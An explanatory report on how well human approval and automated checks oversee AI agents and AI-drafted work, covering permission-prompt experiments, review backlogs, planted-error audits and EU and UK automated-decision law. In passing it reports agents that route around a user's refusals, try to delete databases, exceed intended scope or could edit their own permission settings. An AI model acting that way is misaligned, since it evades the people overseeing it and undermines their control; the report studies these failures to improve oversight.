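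Usage data show that people approved 97% of Claude's permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it presented before starting work. The 97% is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are safe. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of requests. Users may also reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently, but people who reject 39% of plans are clearly reading them.

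The experiment is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. The testers stopped it 143 times, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. From the published overlap between the two, one can work out the rest:

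| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding these testers to the automated check would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. A second check is most useful when it catches what the first one misses, but the testers stopped only six (5%) of the 116 commands that the automated check let through, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

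Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. That fits approval fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue cannot be the whole explanation, because testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands while they were still fresh.

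The 13.6% figure may not hold for every programmer. The testers were not working on their own code and would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted, so people protecting their own projects might look harder. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the command was blatant. The article also gives no figure for how many safe commands the check blocked in the experiment, and a check that blocked everything would score 100%. The 75-point gap is far too large for these factors to explain all of it, but its size in ordinary work is unknown.

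Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database, which holds the live data a business runs on. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

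This part of the evidence is much weaker because the flagged sessions were not a random sample and users chose their own mode. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts published by Anthropic, an engineer at the software company Gusto describes switching out of auto mode whenever the work touches production systems. If many users do the same, serious accidents will be more common in manual sessions simply because those sessions include more of the work in which such accidents can happen.

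Anthropic had a stake in the result because it was testing its own product, and auto mode lets customers run its models for longer. It published enough detail for readers to see most of the comparison's weaknesses, but no independent group has repeated it.

### An independent experiment with everyday tasks

The results of the closest outside test are less favorable to automation. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were part of the task and 7 went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

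| | Person approves every action | Model decides when to ask | Person sets rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The model detected all seven unrequested actions and sent them to the users, who approved 46% of them. Claude Code's check instead blocks the action first, which may matter as much as detecting it.

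Setting rules in advance did worst. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This put off the decision until the agent asked for approval, and participants then approved two thirds of the actions they had not requested. Yan assigned some members of this group later and not at random, so the exact gap is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that a settings page may not solve approval fatigue.

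The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Yan's participants faced only 18 requests, too few to tire them, and some of the unrequested actions were harmless or even welcome. For example, nearly nine in ten people who saw every request let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Approving each action can work tolerably for a short list of understandable steps, but that is very different from what programmers face when they use an agent all day.

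### The case for replacing routine approvals

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argues that routine approval is a poor safeguard even when reviewers are conscientious. In an interview with the technology news site The Register, reported in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he compares the reviewer to an emergency room nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day. After weeks of false alarms, the nurse responds more slowly and eventually misses a real one. He says reviewers of agents start well, then do "an okay job, and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

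Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs record which employee it acted for. Whoever deployed the agent is accountable for an outage it causes, even if nobody approved the command. Fixed rules forbid destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of privileges, and further limits depend on the task. This keeps someone accountable without requiring a person to approve each command, but holding that person accountable does not prevent the outage.

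Long tasks need better checks because small error rates compound. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services (AWS), told a conference that an error rate of 0.1% per step over 1,000 steps leaves about a 35% chance of success (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*). The exact figure is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, if the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task. Suppose a reviewer catches 13.6% of those errors and the agent then does the step correctly. The chance of success rises to 42%. With a check that catches 89%, it rises to 90%. Dangerous commands differ from ordinary errors, so these borrowed catch rates only illustrate how much the quality of a check matters over a long task.

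Garman was introducing AWS Greenlight, which lets a customer write limits for an agent and uses mathematical logic to prove that the agent cannot cross them, according to Wheatley's *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (2026). OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, instead hands approvals to a separate reviewing agent, according to Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*.

A proof is stronger than a classifier's guess, but it shows only whether an action follows the rule. A rule that the agent may email only approved recipients would have let report.csv through. To stop that file, the software has to track where its contents came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files an agent makes from which others. It detected 89% of the violations in their tests, and when they let it block actions, the share of runs in which one agent caused an unsafe effect fell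 from 43.3% to 5.0%.

Amazon still recommends and uses human review. AWS advises customers who automate claims to begin with a person approving each decision, then let the agent settle routine cases, and remove approval only for types of case where the agent has stayed accurate. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Amazon had senior engineers review more AI-assisted changes after costly incidents in its retail business, including one that involved advice an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon disputes how far AI was to blame. Brandwine's criticism applies mainly to employees who click "allow" 200 times a day, and less to a senior engineer who reads a complete change before it goes live.

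### The case for keeping a person at every step

Some users want to decide each time whether an agent may act. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22% refused to give blanket permission, and Yan's participants overwhelmingly chose "ask". A good argument for this position is that only the user knows what they meant. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too, all within its permissions. An automated check that knows the user's instructions may catch such a case, but instructions are often vague, and the person who wrote them can tell at a glance that the agent has done something they didn't intend.

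Automated checks also fail unnoticed. The 116 dangerous commands that Anthropic's check allowed would have run without an approval prompt. When an action cannot be undone, even a distracted person adds a small chance of stopping it.

If a person must approve everything an agent does, each trivial request takes attention away from the few actions that deserve it and makes the reviewer less likely to catch a bad one. Such a rule makes sense for an agent that takes a few consequential actions a day, but very little sense for one that asks before it reads a file.

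### Whether approving agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that, over the longer term, "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to pursue their own goals while supervising the agent, and the more work the agent does, the less they practise the skills needed to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because operators of a reliable system get the least practice but have to take over in the hardest situations.

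The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and train on it. A tired user approves confident, easily skimmed summaries, so training could favour agents that produce more of them, which would make careful review harder. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and have not measured it. The risk is a good reason for developers not to train on unchecked approvals.

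One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent waits for permission to act, possibly when it is already 30 steps into a plan. Experienced users interrupt agents more often, which is some evidence of adaptation but doesn't show that they interrupt at the right moments. There is also little evidence of lasting harm to skill. Anthropic's testers got worse within a session, but this was fatigue, which may go away with rest.

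The paper's alternatives to approving everything include letting agents act freely within stated limits, having software check whatever needs no judgement, and showing a person a complete unit of work instead of its fragments. Unlike the advocates of automation, Mitchell and colleagues warn that if software handles all the routine decisions, the user may know too little about the work to make the remaining ones well. They therefore want people to keep doing some of the task without AI.

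### Approving plans, limits and finished work

The remaining option is to have people make fewer, larger decisions. A person can approve the plan and the limits before the agent starts work, then review the result when it finishes. Of the programmers Salerno and colleagues surveyed, half already set constraints in advance, and about half check the output when the agent has finished.

A plan is easier to judge than a command because it shows what the actions are for. If the register's agent proposed to "compare the four charger reports, ask two customers for photos and draft one warning", the reviewer could object that two of the reports concern a different charger. The reviewer would not see that problem when approving the 40 actions separately. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, but the agent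 may act differently. It should have to ask for approval again when it departs from the plan, and software should check its actions against the plan because the user will not be watching.

Limits on what an agent may do without approval need to match the damage it could cause. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientists in which agents can read logs and documentation and edit files inside the user's project without asking. They need approval to write anywhere else in the user's home directory or to submit a computing job. The designers had noticed that an agent able to edit its own settings file could change its own permissions.

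A refusal can also be too narrow. One programmer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues turned down several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued another way. The programmer could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusal. Brandwine has seen the same behavior in agents trying to delete a database, and finds that explaining the reason ("it would disrupt the live service") works far better than simply denying permission. An agent may still not follow an explanation in its prompt, so the register would also need to withhold the database password.

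Reviewing an agent's work after it is finished is suitable when the work takes effect only once someone accepts it. At the self-driving company Nuro, according to Vorwerck, an engineer started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. None had gone live, so the engineer could still reject all three. Actions that take effect immediately, such as sending an email or deleting a production database, need review beforehand. The Nuro engineer reads every code review that Claude writes to a colleague before sending it, and a manager at Garner Health has set auto mode so that it never approves messages to other people.

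Anthropic similarly advises users to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, even though its own testers did so badly at reviewing commands. The advice is consistent with that result if such reviews are rare and the reviewer knows the system and has time to think, but the experiment did not test people under those conditions.

The register could eliminate most of the 3,360 requests by letting its agent search and read without asking and write only to the holding area, where a mistake harms nobody outside. A person would approve each email to a customer and each finished warning. If a quarter of the 84 cases needed an email, that would leave 105 decisions a day, with about four and a half minutes for each.

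## Managing the workload, auditing the reviews and correcting errors

Reviewers can only catch errors in what they have time to read. The register receives 84 drafts a day, which take 8.4 hours to review at six minutes each. Its one reviewer has seven hours a day for them and finishes 70, so the backlog grows by 14 drafts a day and reaches 280 after 20 working days. If the reviewer takes the oldest first, a new warning about a burning charger then waits four working days before anyone reads it.

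### What it costs to clear the queue

A second full-time reviewer would raise capacity to 140 drafts a day, enough to review the day's 84 new drafts and 56 from the backlog, which would be cleared in five days. Keeping the backlog from growing would take only 14 more reviews a day, which would cost €140 at €10 each.

Review teams need more capacity than the average day requires, because a reviewer cannot use spare time on a quiet Monday to review drafts that arrive on Tuesday. In the standard model of one reviewer with random arrivals and review times, the average number of drafts waiting or under review is ρ / (1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that the work takes up. That average is 4 drafts at 80% and 19 at 95%, and at 100% the queue grows without limit.

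The register could instead produce fewer drafts by raising the score at which its system flags a report. If it dropped 14 of the 54 drafts that score 0.70, and the score could not separate good drafts from bad ones within that group, about four dangerous products a day would go without warnings. Merging reports about the same product, so that four reports about one charger produce one draft, would do much less harm.

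Ranking the drafts gets the urgent ones read first but doesn't shorten the queue. A reviewer who starts with the highest scores each day reads all 30 drafts at 0.90 and 40 of those at 0.70, leaving the same kind of draft unread every evening. After 20 days, the 280 unread drafts include about 78 dangerous products. Some drafts are never reviewed, whereas without ranking they would all be reviewed after a four-day wait.

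Finally, the reviewer could spend five minutes on each draft instead of six and finish all 84. But if the catch rate fell from 75% to 65%, the register would publish about five more wrong warnings a day. At €2,000 each, they would do €9,600 of harm to save €140 of staff time. How far the catch rate would fall is unknown. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on short financial briefs that contained nine figures, some with one figure wrong. The AI caught a third of the errors when it could look up one line of a company's accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine. People may behave differently, but they also can't find an error in a figure they have no time to check.

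### The curl project

Volunteers often cannot hire anyone to help. curl is a free program and software library for transferring data, with an estimated 30 billion installations. Anyone may report a suspected security flaw in it, and a small team of maintainers decides whether the flaw is real, fixes it and publishes an advisory. In September 2025, seven people received three or four reports a week and took from a few hours to several days to assess each one, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), by the project's founder.

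Many reports at that time came from AI tools and were false. Stenberg tried several ways to reduce them, according to LWN, a news site about free software. A form asked reporters whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Reporters he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The project also stopped paying for confirmed flaws at the end of January 2026.

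By spring the false reports had almost disappeared, but the workload had grown. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) put the number of reports at about double the 2025 rate. Of these, 15–16% were confirmed as vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before the flood. Ending payments may have driven away people who submitted guesses, but AI tools also improved in the same months, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

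Accurate reports turned out to be harder to handle than false ones. The team can close a false report once someone recognizes it as false. For a real flaw, they have to write a patch, work out when the flaw entered the code, draft an advisory and discuss it with the person who found it. In May, when more than one report a day was arriving, Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) that he was spending almost every working day on this work. He warned that the backlog "just grows" unless the team handles reports as fast as they come in.

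In July the team closed its submission form for a month. *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) sums up the result as "fine". The maintainers rested and caught up on other work, and no emergency arose. Stenberg could not yet rule out that attackers had gained from the pause, and expected some reports to have piled up. A product-safety register doesn't have this option, because products such as chargers can catch fire at any time.

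Reports peaked in October, when about ten a day arrived for several days running, according to Stenberg's weekly report of 24 October 2026. That was about 20 times the rate of a year earlier. The team responded by dividing reports by severity. Since 26 October, reporters have had to post flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them, and only high and critical ones stay private. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) acknowledges that each report still takes as much work, though more people may share it, and that attackers get slightly longer to exploit a flaw. More than 90% of recent submissions had been below high severity, so the rule made most of the work public.

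The project did get help, but the helpers' work also needed review. In his weekly report of 21 November 2026, Stenberg wrote that the project had accepted code from over 200 people that year, a record, and that he was spending more of his own time checking contributions. The project had already limited each contributor to two open pull requests at a time.

The curl project asked to take part in Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that searches free software for security flaws, and in November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports identified something worth fixing, but the system had greatly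 overstated how serious most of them were.

The team had also become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, because an ordinary bug needs no advisory. This saves work, but it makes the 11% confirmation rate hard to compare with the earlier 15–16%. When another 25 low-severity findings arrived in early December, the team postponed them all until after its next release.

Donald Knuth, who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, has welcomed reports of errors in his books for more than fifty years, and he insists on verifying each one himself. In *Moratorium* (Knuth, 2026), he announces that he will not look at reports sent after 25 November until he has posted an updated list of errors for the book concerned. He chose this remedy after sampling recent reports at random and finding that the vast majority repeated what others had already sent. A public list of known errors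 is an easy way to prevent such repeats.

### When editing a draft takes longer than writing one

The six-minute average assumes that the drafts save time. Dartmouth's July 2026 press release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, warns that doctors may spend longer editing an AI-drafted reply than writing their own. It refers to an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care staff at a rural American health system.

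*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) supports a narrower claim. The researchers used nearly all of the 146,000 conversations as training data and tested the drafts on 700 other cases, comparing each draft with a clinician's reply. A language model marked which parts matched and what the clinician would have to add or delete. Its judgements agreed with those of human experts 96% of the time, but no doctor edited a draft and nobody measured how long anything took.

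The best result came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, on 100 partly synthetic messages. Its drafts contained 43% of what the clinician had written, but only 20% of the drafts' content matched the clinician's reply. Seegmiller and colleagues combine these figures to estimate that the drafts would reduce editing by 26%. Most of the remaining work would be deletion. The models' drafts also tended to give advice where a doctor would have asked a question. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, compared with 2% of drafts from models without special instructions. When a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea, the AI draft was about her diet, while the doctor asked whether she might be pregnant.

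The 26% reduction in editing is similar to what a colleague's reply would achieve. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it reduced editing by 24%. Clinicians evidently write very different replies to the same message, so a draft can be medically sound and still need a lot of changes to suit the person signing it.

Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, estimates that a doctor who has to change 75% of a draft may do better to start over, and guesses that drafts help substantially only when the doctor changes less than 30%. These often-repeated thresholds are an experienced user's estimates, and the Dartmouth team has not yet studied actual editing time.

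A Dutch university hospital did measure it. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, followed 100 clinicians who answered 919 messages and could start each reply from an AI draft or a blank page. These are the median times in seconds:

| How the clinician began | Reading | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank page | 34 | 88 | 157 |
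| Draft, at least a tenth of its wording kept | 53 | 74 | 153 |
| Draft, almost all of it discarded | 54 | 100 | 171 |

Clinicians who used the draft wrote faster, but reading it first took up the time they saved, and the four-second difference in total time could easily be chance. They also chose when to use a draft, presumably when it looked good, so the results might have been worse if everyone had been required to use one. But the replies based on drafts were longer, at 54 words against 34, so those patients got more text for the same effort.

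The register can time its reviewers to find what share of drafts they must keep for the drafts to save time. Suppose a reviewer takes ten minutes to write a warning from scratch and four minutes to read a draft, then either keeps the draft or starts again. Drafts save time only if the reviewer keeps more than 40% of them. The time saved is not worth it, though, if a tired reviewer keeps a bad draft to avoid ten minutes of writing.

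### Why the approval rate is not enough

Once the workload is manageable, the register still has to find out whether its reviewer catches errors. The approval rate is easy to calculate but almost useless for this. The reviewer who catches 75% of wrong drafts approves 45 of the day's 84, of which 33 are right and 12 wrong. Someone who approved 45 drafts at random would have the same approval rate, but about 19 of those drafts would be right and 26 wrong.

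Counting known errors is a better start. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record every defect in AI-written work and whether someone found it during review, between review and release, or after release. Over 20 working days, a register kept this way might record 720 wrong drafts that the reviewer stopped and 80 wrong warnings that manufacturers or customers later complained about, which suggests a catch rate of 90%. But the reviewer let through 240 wrong warnings in total, 160 of which drew no complaint, so the true catch rate is 75%. Relying on complaints overstates the catch rate whenever some errors go unreported.

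### Planted errors

Staff can measure the catch rate directly by planting drafts with known errors in the queue. If the reviewer catches 30 of 40, the estimated catch rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 60% to 86%. Narrowing the interval to five points either way would take about 290 planted drafts. If the register plants two a day, it will reach its first 40 in 20 working days, and the reviewer will spend 12 minutes a day on them. The publishing program must block these drafts even when the reviewer approves them, or the test will put false warnings on the website.

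Airports have done this for years with a system called threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of real luggage. Security officers learn at once whether they spotted them. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one European airport detected 88% of the inserted items. At many airports, officers who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening. The fake threats also keep officers in practice when real ones are rare, as wrong drafts would become at the register if its system improved.

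The 88% figure may overstate the officers' performance. When 51 of them examined a sample of the images, they judged that 34% contained a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found such problems in 65% of images with loose items in a tray, compared with 8% of those showing a bag. Officers can learn to look for signs of a fake image instead of a weapon. The register should therefore base its planted errors on real mistakes its system has made.

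Some of the planted errors should be omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best caught 71 and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were passages Litvak had deleted. Human reviewers might catch different errors, but a register that planted only misspelt product names would not be testing whether its reviewers notice missing lamps.

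The reviewer should see the result soon after each decision, because a secret test looks like a trap. If managers punish every missed error, the reviewer will reject anything doubtful. This catches a larger share of errors but also blocks good warnings, so managers also need to track how many correct drafts the reviewer rejects.

### Random audits

A random audit measures how many wrong warnings reach the public, whereas planted errors test the reviewer. A second person takes a random sample of approved warnings and investigates each one by phoning the customer or sending the product to a laboratory. At the current rate of 12 wrong warnings in 45, an audit of 300 would find about 80 wrong warnings.

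If an audit of 300 warnings finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. At a rate of exactly 1%, the chance of drawing 300 correct warnings in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives the same limit. This limit assumes that the auditor notices every error. An auditor who notices only three out of four can rule out only rates above about 1.3%.

Auditors also need a written definition of an error. *One note in three* (2026) compares audits of AI-written medical notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the errors. Each team's reviewers applied their own standard, so nobody can tell how much of that spread came from the AI products and how much from the reviewers. If two auditors checked some of the same warnings, their results would show how far they agree.

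The sample should include reports that the system never flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on American food benefits. It first assumed that AI flagged 80% of the errors it could detect, then lowered this to 60%. At 60%, checking only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to their target for payment errors, and adding ordinary checks raised that number to 25. These counts depend on the assumed success rates.

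### What nobody learns about rejected cases

An organisation that has collected thousands of decisions will want to retrain its system on them, but it knows the outcomes of only some cases. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting it at a company that made small loans. When the AI system would have refused a loan that the officers approved, the company could tell from repayment records which of them had been right. It had no such records for applicants the officers had refused but the system would have accepted.

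Errors in the register's published warnings usually come to light, because the manufacturer disputes the warning and a laboratory tests the product. Rejecting a draft closes the case, so a wrong rejection can go unnoticed. Suppose the three drafts that the reviewer wrongly rejects each day are all about toys. A classifier trained on these decisions would score toy reports as less serious and eventually stop flagging them. The reviewer's error rate would then appear to improve, because no toy reports would reach the queue to be wrongly rejected.

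Training on confirmed outcomes instead of the reviewer's decisions does not solve this if the outcomes come only from approved cases. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that such a system can end up as far from the right answer as its settings allow. In a version of their loan example, 90% of applicants belong to one group and 10% to another, and all of them would repay. The model has one setting, which ranges from zero to a maximum, and higher values favour the small group more. With full information, the best setting is zero. But if it starts even slightly above zero, the lender accepts only the small group, sees that all of them repay, and on retraining moves the setting to its maximum. The lender then refuses 90% of the applicants who would repay, but its records show no mistakes because they include outcomes only for the applicants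 it accepted.

Standard statistical corrections give more weight to approved cases that resemble the rejected ones. They can't help where no similar case was approved, and De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such corrections often fail. They suggest trusting experts' judgement on cases where experts consistently agree. The system can then learn from those judgements, but if all the experts underestimate toys, it will learn to do the same. Valdrighi and colleagues instead assume that each unknown outcome lies within a range, and train the model against the worst case in that range. In their simulated lending experiments, this worked almost as well as knowing every outcome. How well it works elsewhere depends on having a sensible range.

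The register can investigate a rejected report without publishing anything, whereas a bank can find out whether a refused applicant would repay only by risking the money. The register's reviewer rejects about 780 drafts in 20 working days, 60 of them wrongly, so investigating a random 100 of the rejected drafts should uncover seven or eight mistakes. If most of the mistakes involve toys, staff know what to fix and have correct examples for retraining.

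### Correcting an error after publication

Suppose a laboratory finds that the charger was harmless and that the lamp had scorched the duvet. By then the warning about the charger is on the website and has been emailed to 50,000 subscribers. Shops may have copied the warning and stopped selling the charger. The warning may also be in later drafts, on the statistics page and in the training data. Staff can trace copies inside the register if every program that uses a warning stores that warning's identifier. They need a list of who received the warning to trace copies outside the register.

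The register should replace the text with a dated correction at the same web address. If it deleted the page, someone following a link from a shop's website would not learn that the warning had been wrong. Staff should send the correction through every channel that carried the original warning, and contact the manufacturer, the shops and the customer directly. A person still needs to approve the correction, but it should go to the front of the queue because delay prolongs the harm.

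Published errors take more work to correct in software, because projects cannot recall the copies already on people's devices. Stenberg wrote in his weekly report of 5 December 2026 that, for the release due four days later, the curl team had 19 advisories to publish and was adding 43 fixes to three older versions that it still maintains.

One discovered error is also a reason to look for others. If the language model left out the lamp, it may have left out similar details elsewhere. Staff can use the model version in each draft's record to find and reread other warnings drafted by the same version. Outsiders should also be able to challenge rejections. *Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that the curl team will reopen a report it has assessed and marked "no vulnerability" if someone offers a convincing argument. For the register, this would mean letting customers ask for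 a second look if their report led to no warning.

Before the system starts running, staff should decide which errors would make them stop it, because people with a backlog and a deadline can always find a reason to treat the latest mistake as an exception. For example, the register publishes simple recall notices without review because its staff believe only 0.5% are wrong. They could audit 100 of these notices a week and suspend unreviewed publication if they find at least three errors. If the error rate really is 0.5%, the audit would trigger a suspension in only 1.4% of weeks. If the rate is 5%, there is an 88% chance that it would trigger one in the first week. Staff should also suspend unreviewed publication after a single error that could get someone hurt, such as a notice that calls a recalled heater safe.

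During a suspension, a person has to review every notice, so 100 notices a week at six minutes each would add ten hours of weekly work. If a register's reviewers have no spare time, it cannot take on this work, and its staff will be tempted to keep the system running. The register therefore needs to have those hours available before a suspension. Before it resumes publishing notices without review, it should repeat its initial check, which requires about 450 notices without an error.

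## When the law treats a decision as human

Until now the register has decided which outputs need a person. For some decisions, the law sets a minimum level of human involvement, and an organisation that leaves people out breaks the law or takes on extra duties. Lawmakers then have to define how much the person must do, because otherwise a company could comply by having someone approve every output without reviewing it. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), a French law of 1978 already barred courts from judging a person's behaviour by automated processing alone.

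### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them "similarly significantly", as the refusal of an online loan does. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and demand that a human step in.

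The leading case on what counts as a decision is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA ruling, from the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU). SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. One of these lenders refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ, who then asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

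The judges rejected that defence. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The score therefore played "a determining role", so calculating it was itself an automated decision. The judges also reasoned that a different ruling would leave OQ with nobody to explain the score. SCHUFA would owe no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain a score that it had not calculated.

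Under the ruling, SCHUFA's position depends on how its customers use its scores. Suppose it sends the same score to two banks. The first refuses everyone below a cut-off, while staff at the second also look at the applicant's salary and savings and often lend anyway. SCHUFA has made a decision about the first bank's applicants but perhaps not about the second's, although it produced the score in the same way for both. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the court relied on the German court's description of lending practice. The judges set no percentage above which a bank "draws strongly" on a score.

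The GDPR protects individuals, so the register's warnings about companies mostly fall outside Article 22. But if the register also scored individual sellers for the risk that their goods were dangerous, and an online marketplace closed the account of almost everyone who scored above 0.90, a seller who lost their income would be in OQ's position. The fact that the marketplace closed the account would not exempt the register from Article 22.

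### Uber's missing reviewers

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under the same article. The case began in 2020, when a French human rights group complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The French regulator, the CNIL, worked on the case and reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that Uber's software had blocked drivers suspected of fraud and drivers with low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions, which cost the drivers their income from Uber.

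Uber disputes part of this, saying that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivation, Euronext reports. If Uber is right about the permanent cases, people reviewed the most serious decisions. But a driver suspended by software on Friday cannot work that weekend, even if a person restores the account on Monday. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human being should have looked at the decisions "first", PPC Land reports.

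The authority did not have to decide how careful a human review must be, because there had been none. The EU's data protection authorities had addressed that question in their 2017 guidelines, which require a person's involvement to be meaningful, not token. They also interpreted Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains, and the SCHUFA ruling confirmed this.

The European Commission has since proposed changes to Article 22 as part of a wider revision of EU digital law. A March 2026 draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop these changes, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position when EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, reviewed the proposals. The existing rules apply until the Council and Parliament agree.

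### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but on 5 February 2026 it replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. British organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Inside Privacy quotes the regulator as describing a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

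The new law states outright what the European guidelines had read into the old one. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains the phrase in draft guidance. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, the reviewer should:

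- review the decision at a point where this can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- consider the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person. Spot-checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as human involvement. In one of the draft's examples, a bank's software sets credit limits and a person looks at a case only if the customer objects. The ICO classes those credit decisions as automated. In another example, a clocking-in system flags an employee who keeps arriving late, and a manager reviews the records before deciding to issue a warning. The manager's decision counts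 as human even though a computer prompted it.

Selective review therefore carries more legal risk than engineering risk. A register that publishes routine notices without review and audits 100 a week can show that its overall error rate is low. If a lender did the same with loan refusals, the ICO would still consider every unchecked refusal an automated decision. The lender could do this lawfully in the UK, but only with the safeguards.

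Many employers seem not to realise that this applies to them. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many who automate recruitment probably rely on solely automated decisions, according to the legal publisher Chambers. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design in which software extracts information from CVs, scores the applicants and produces a shortlist, from which a recruiter makes the final choice. If 1,000 people apply and the recruiter reads only the 50 on the shortlist, software alone has rejected the other 950, even though a person chose who was hired.

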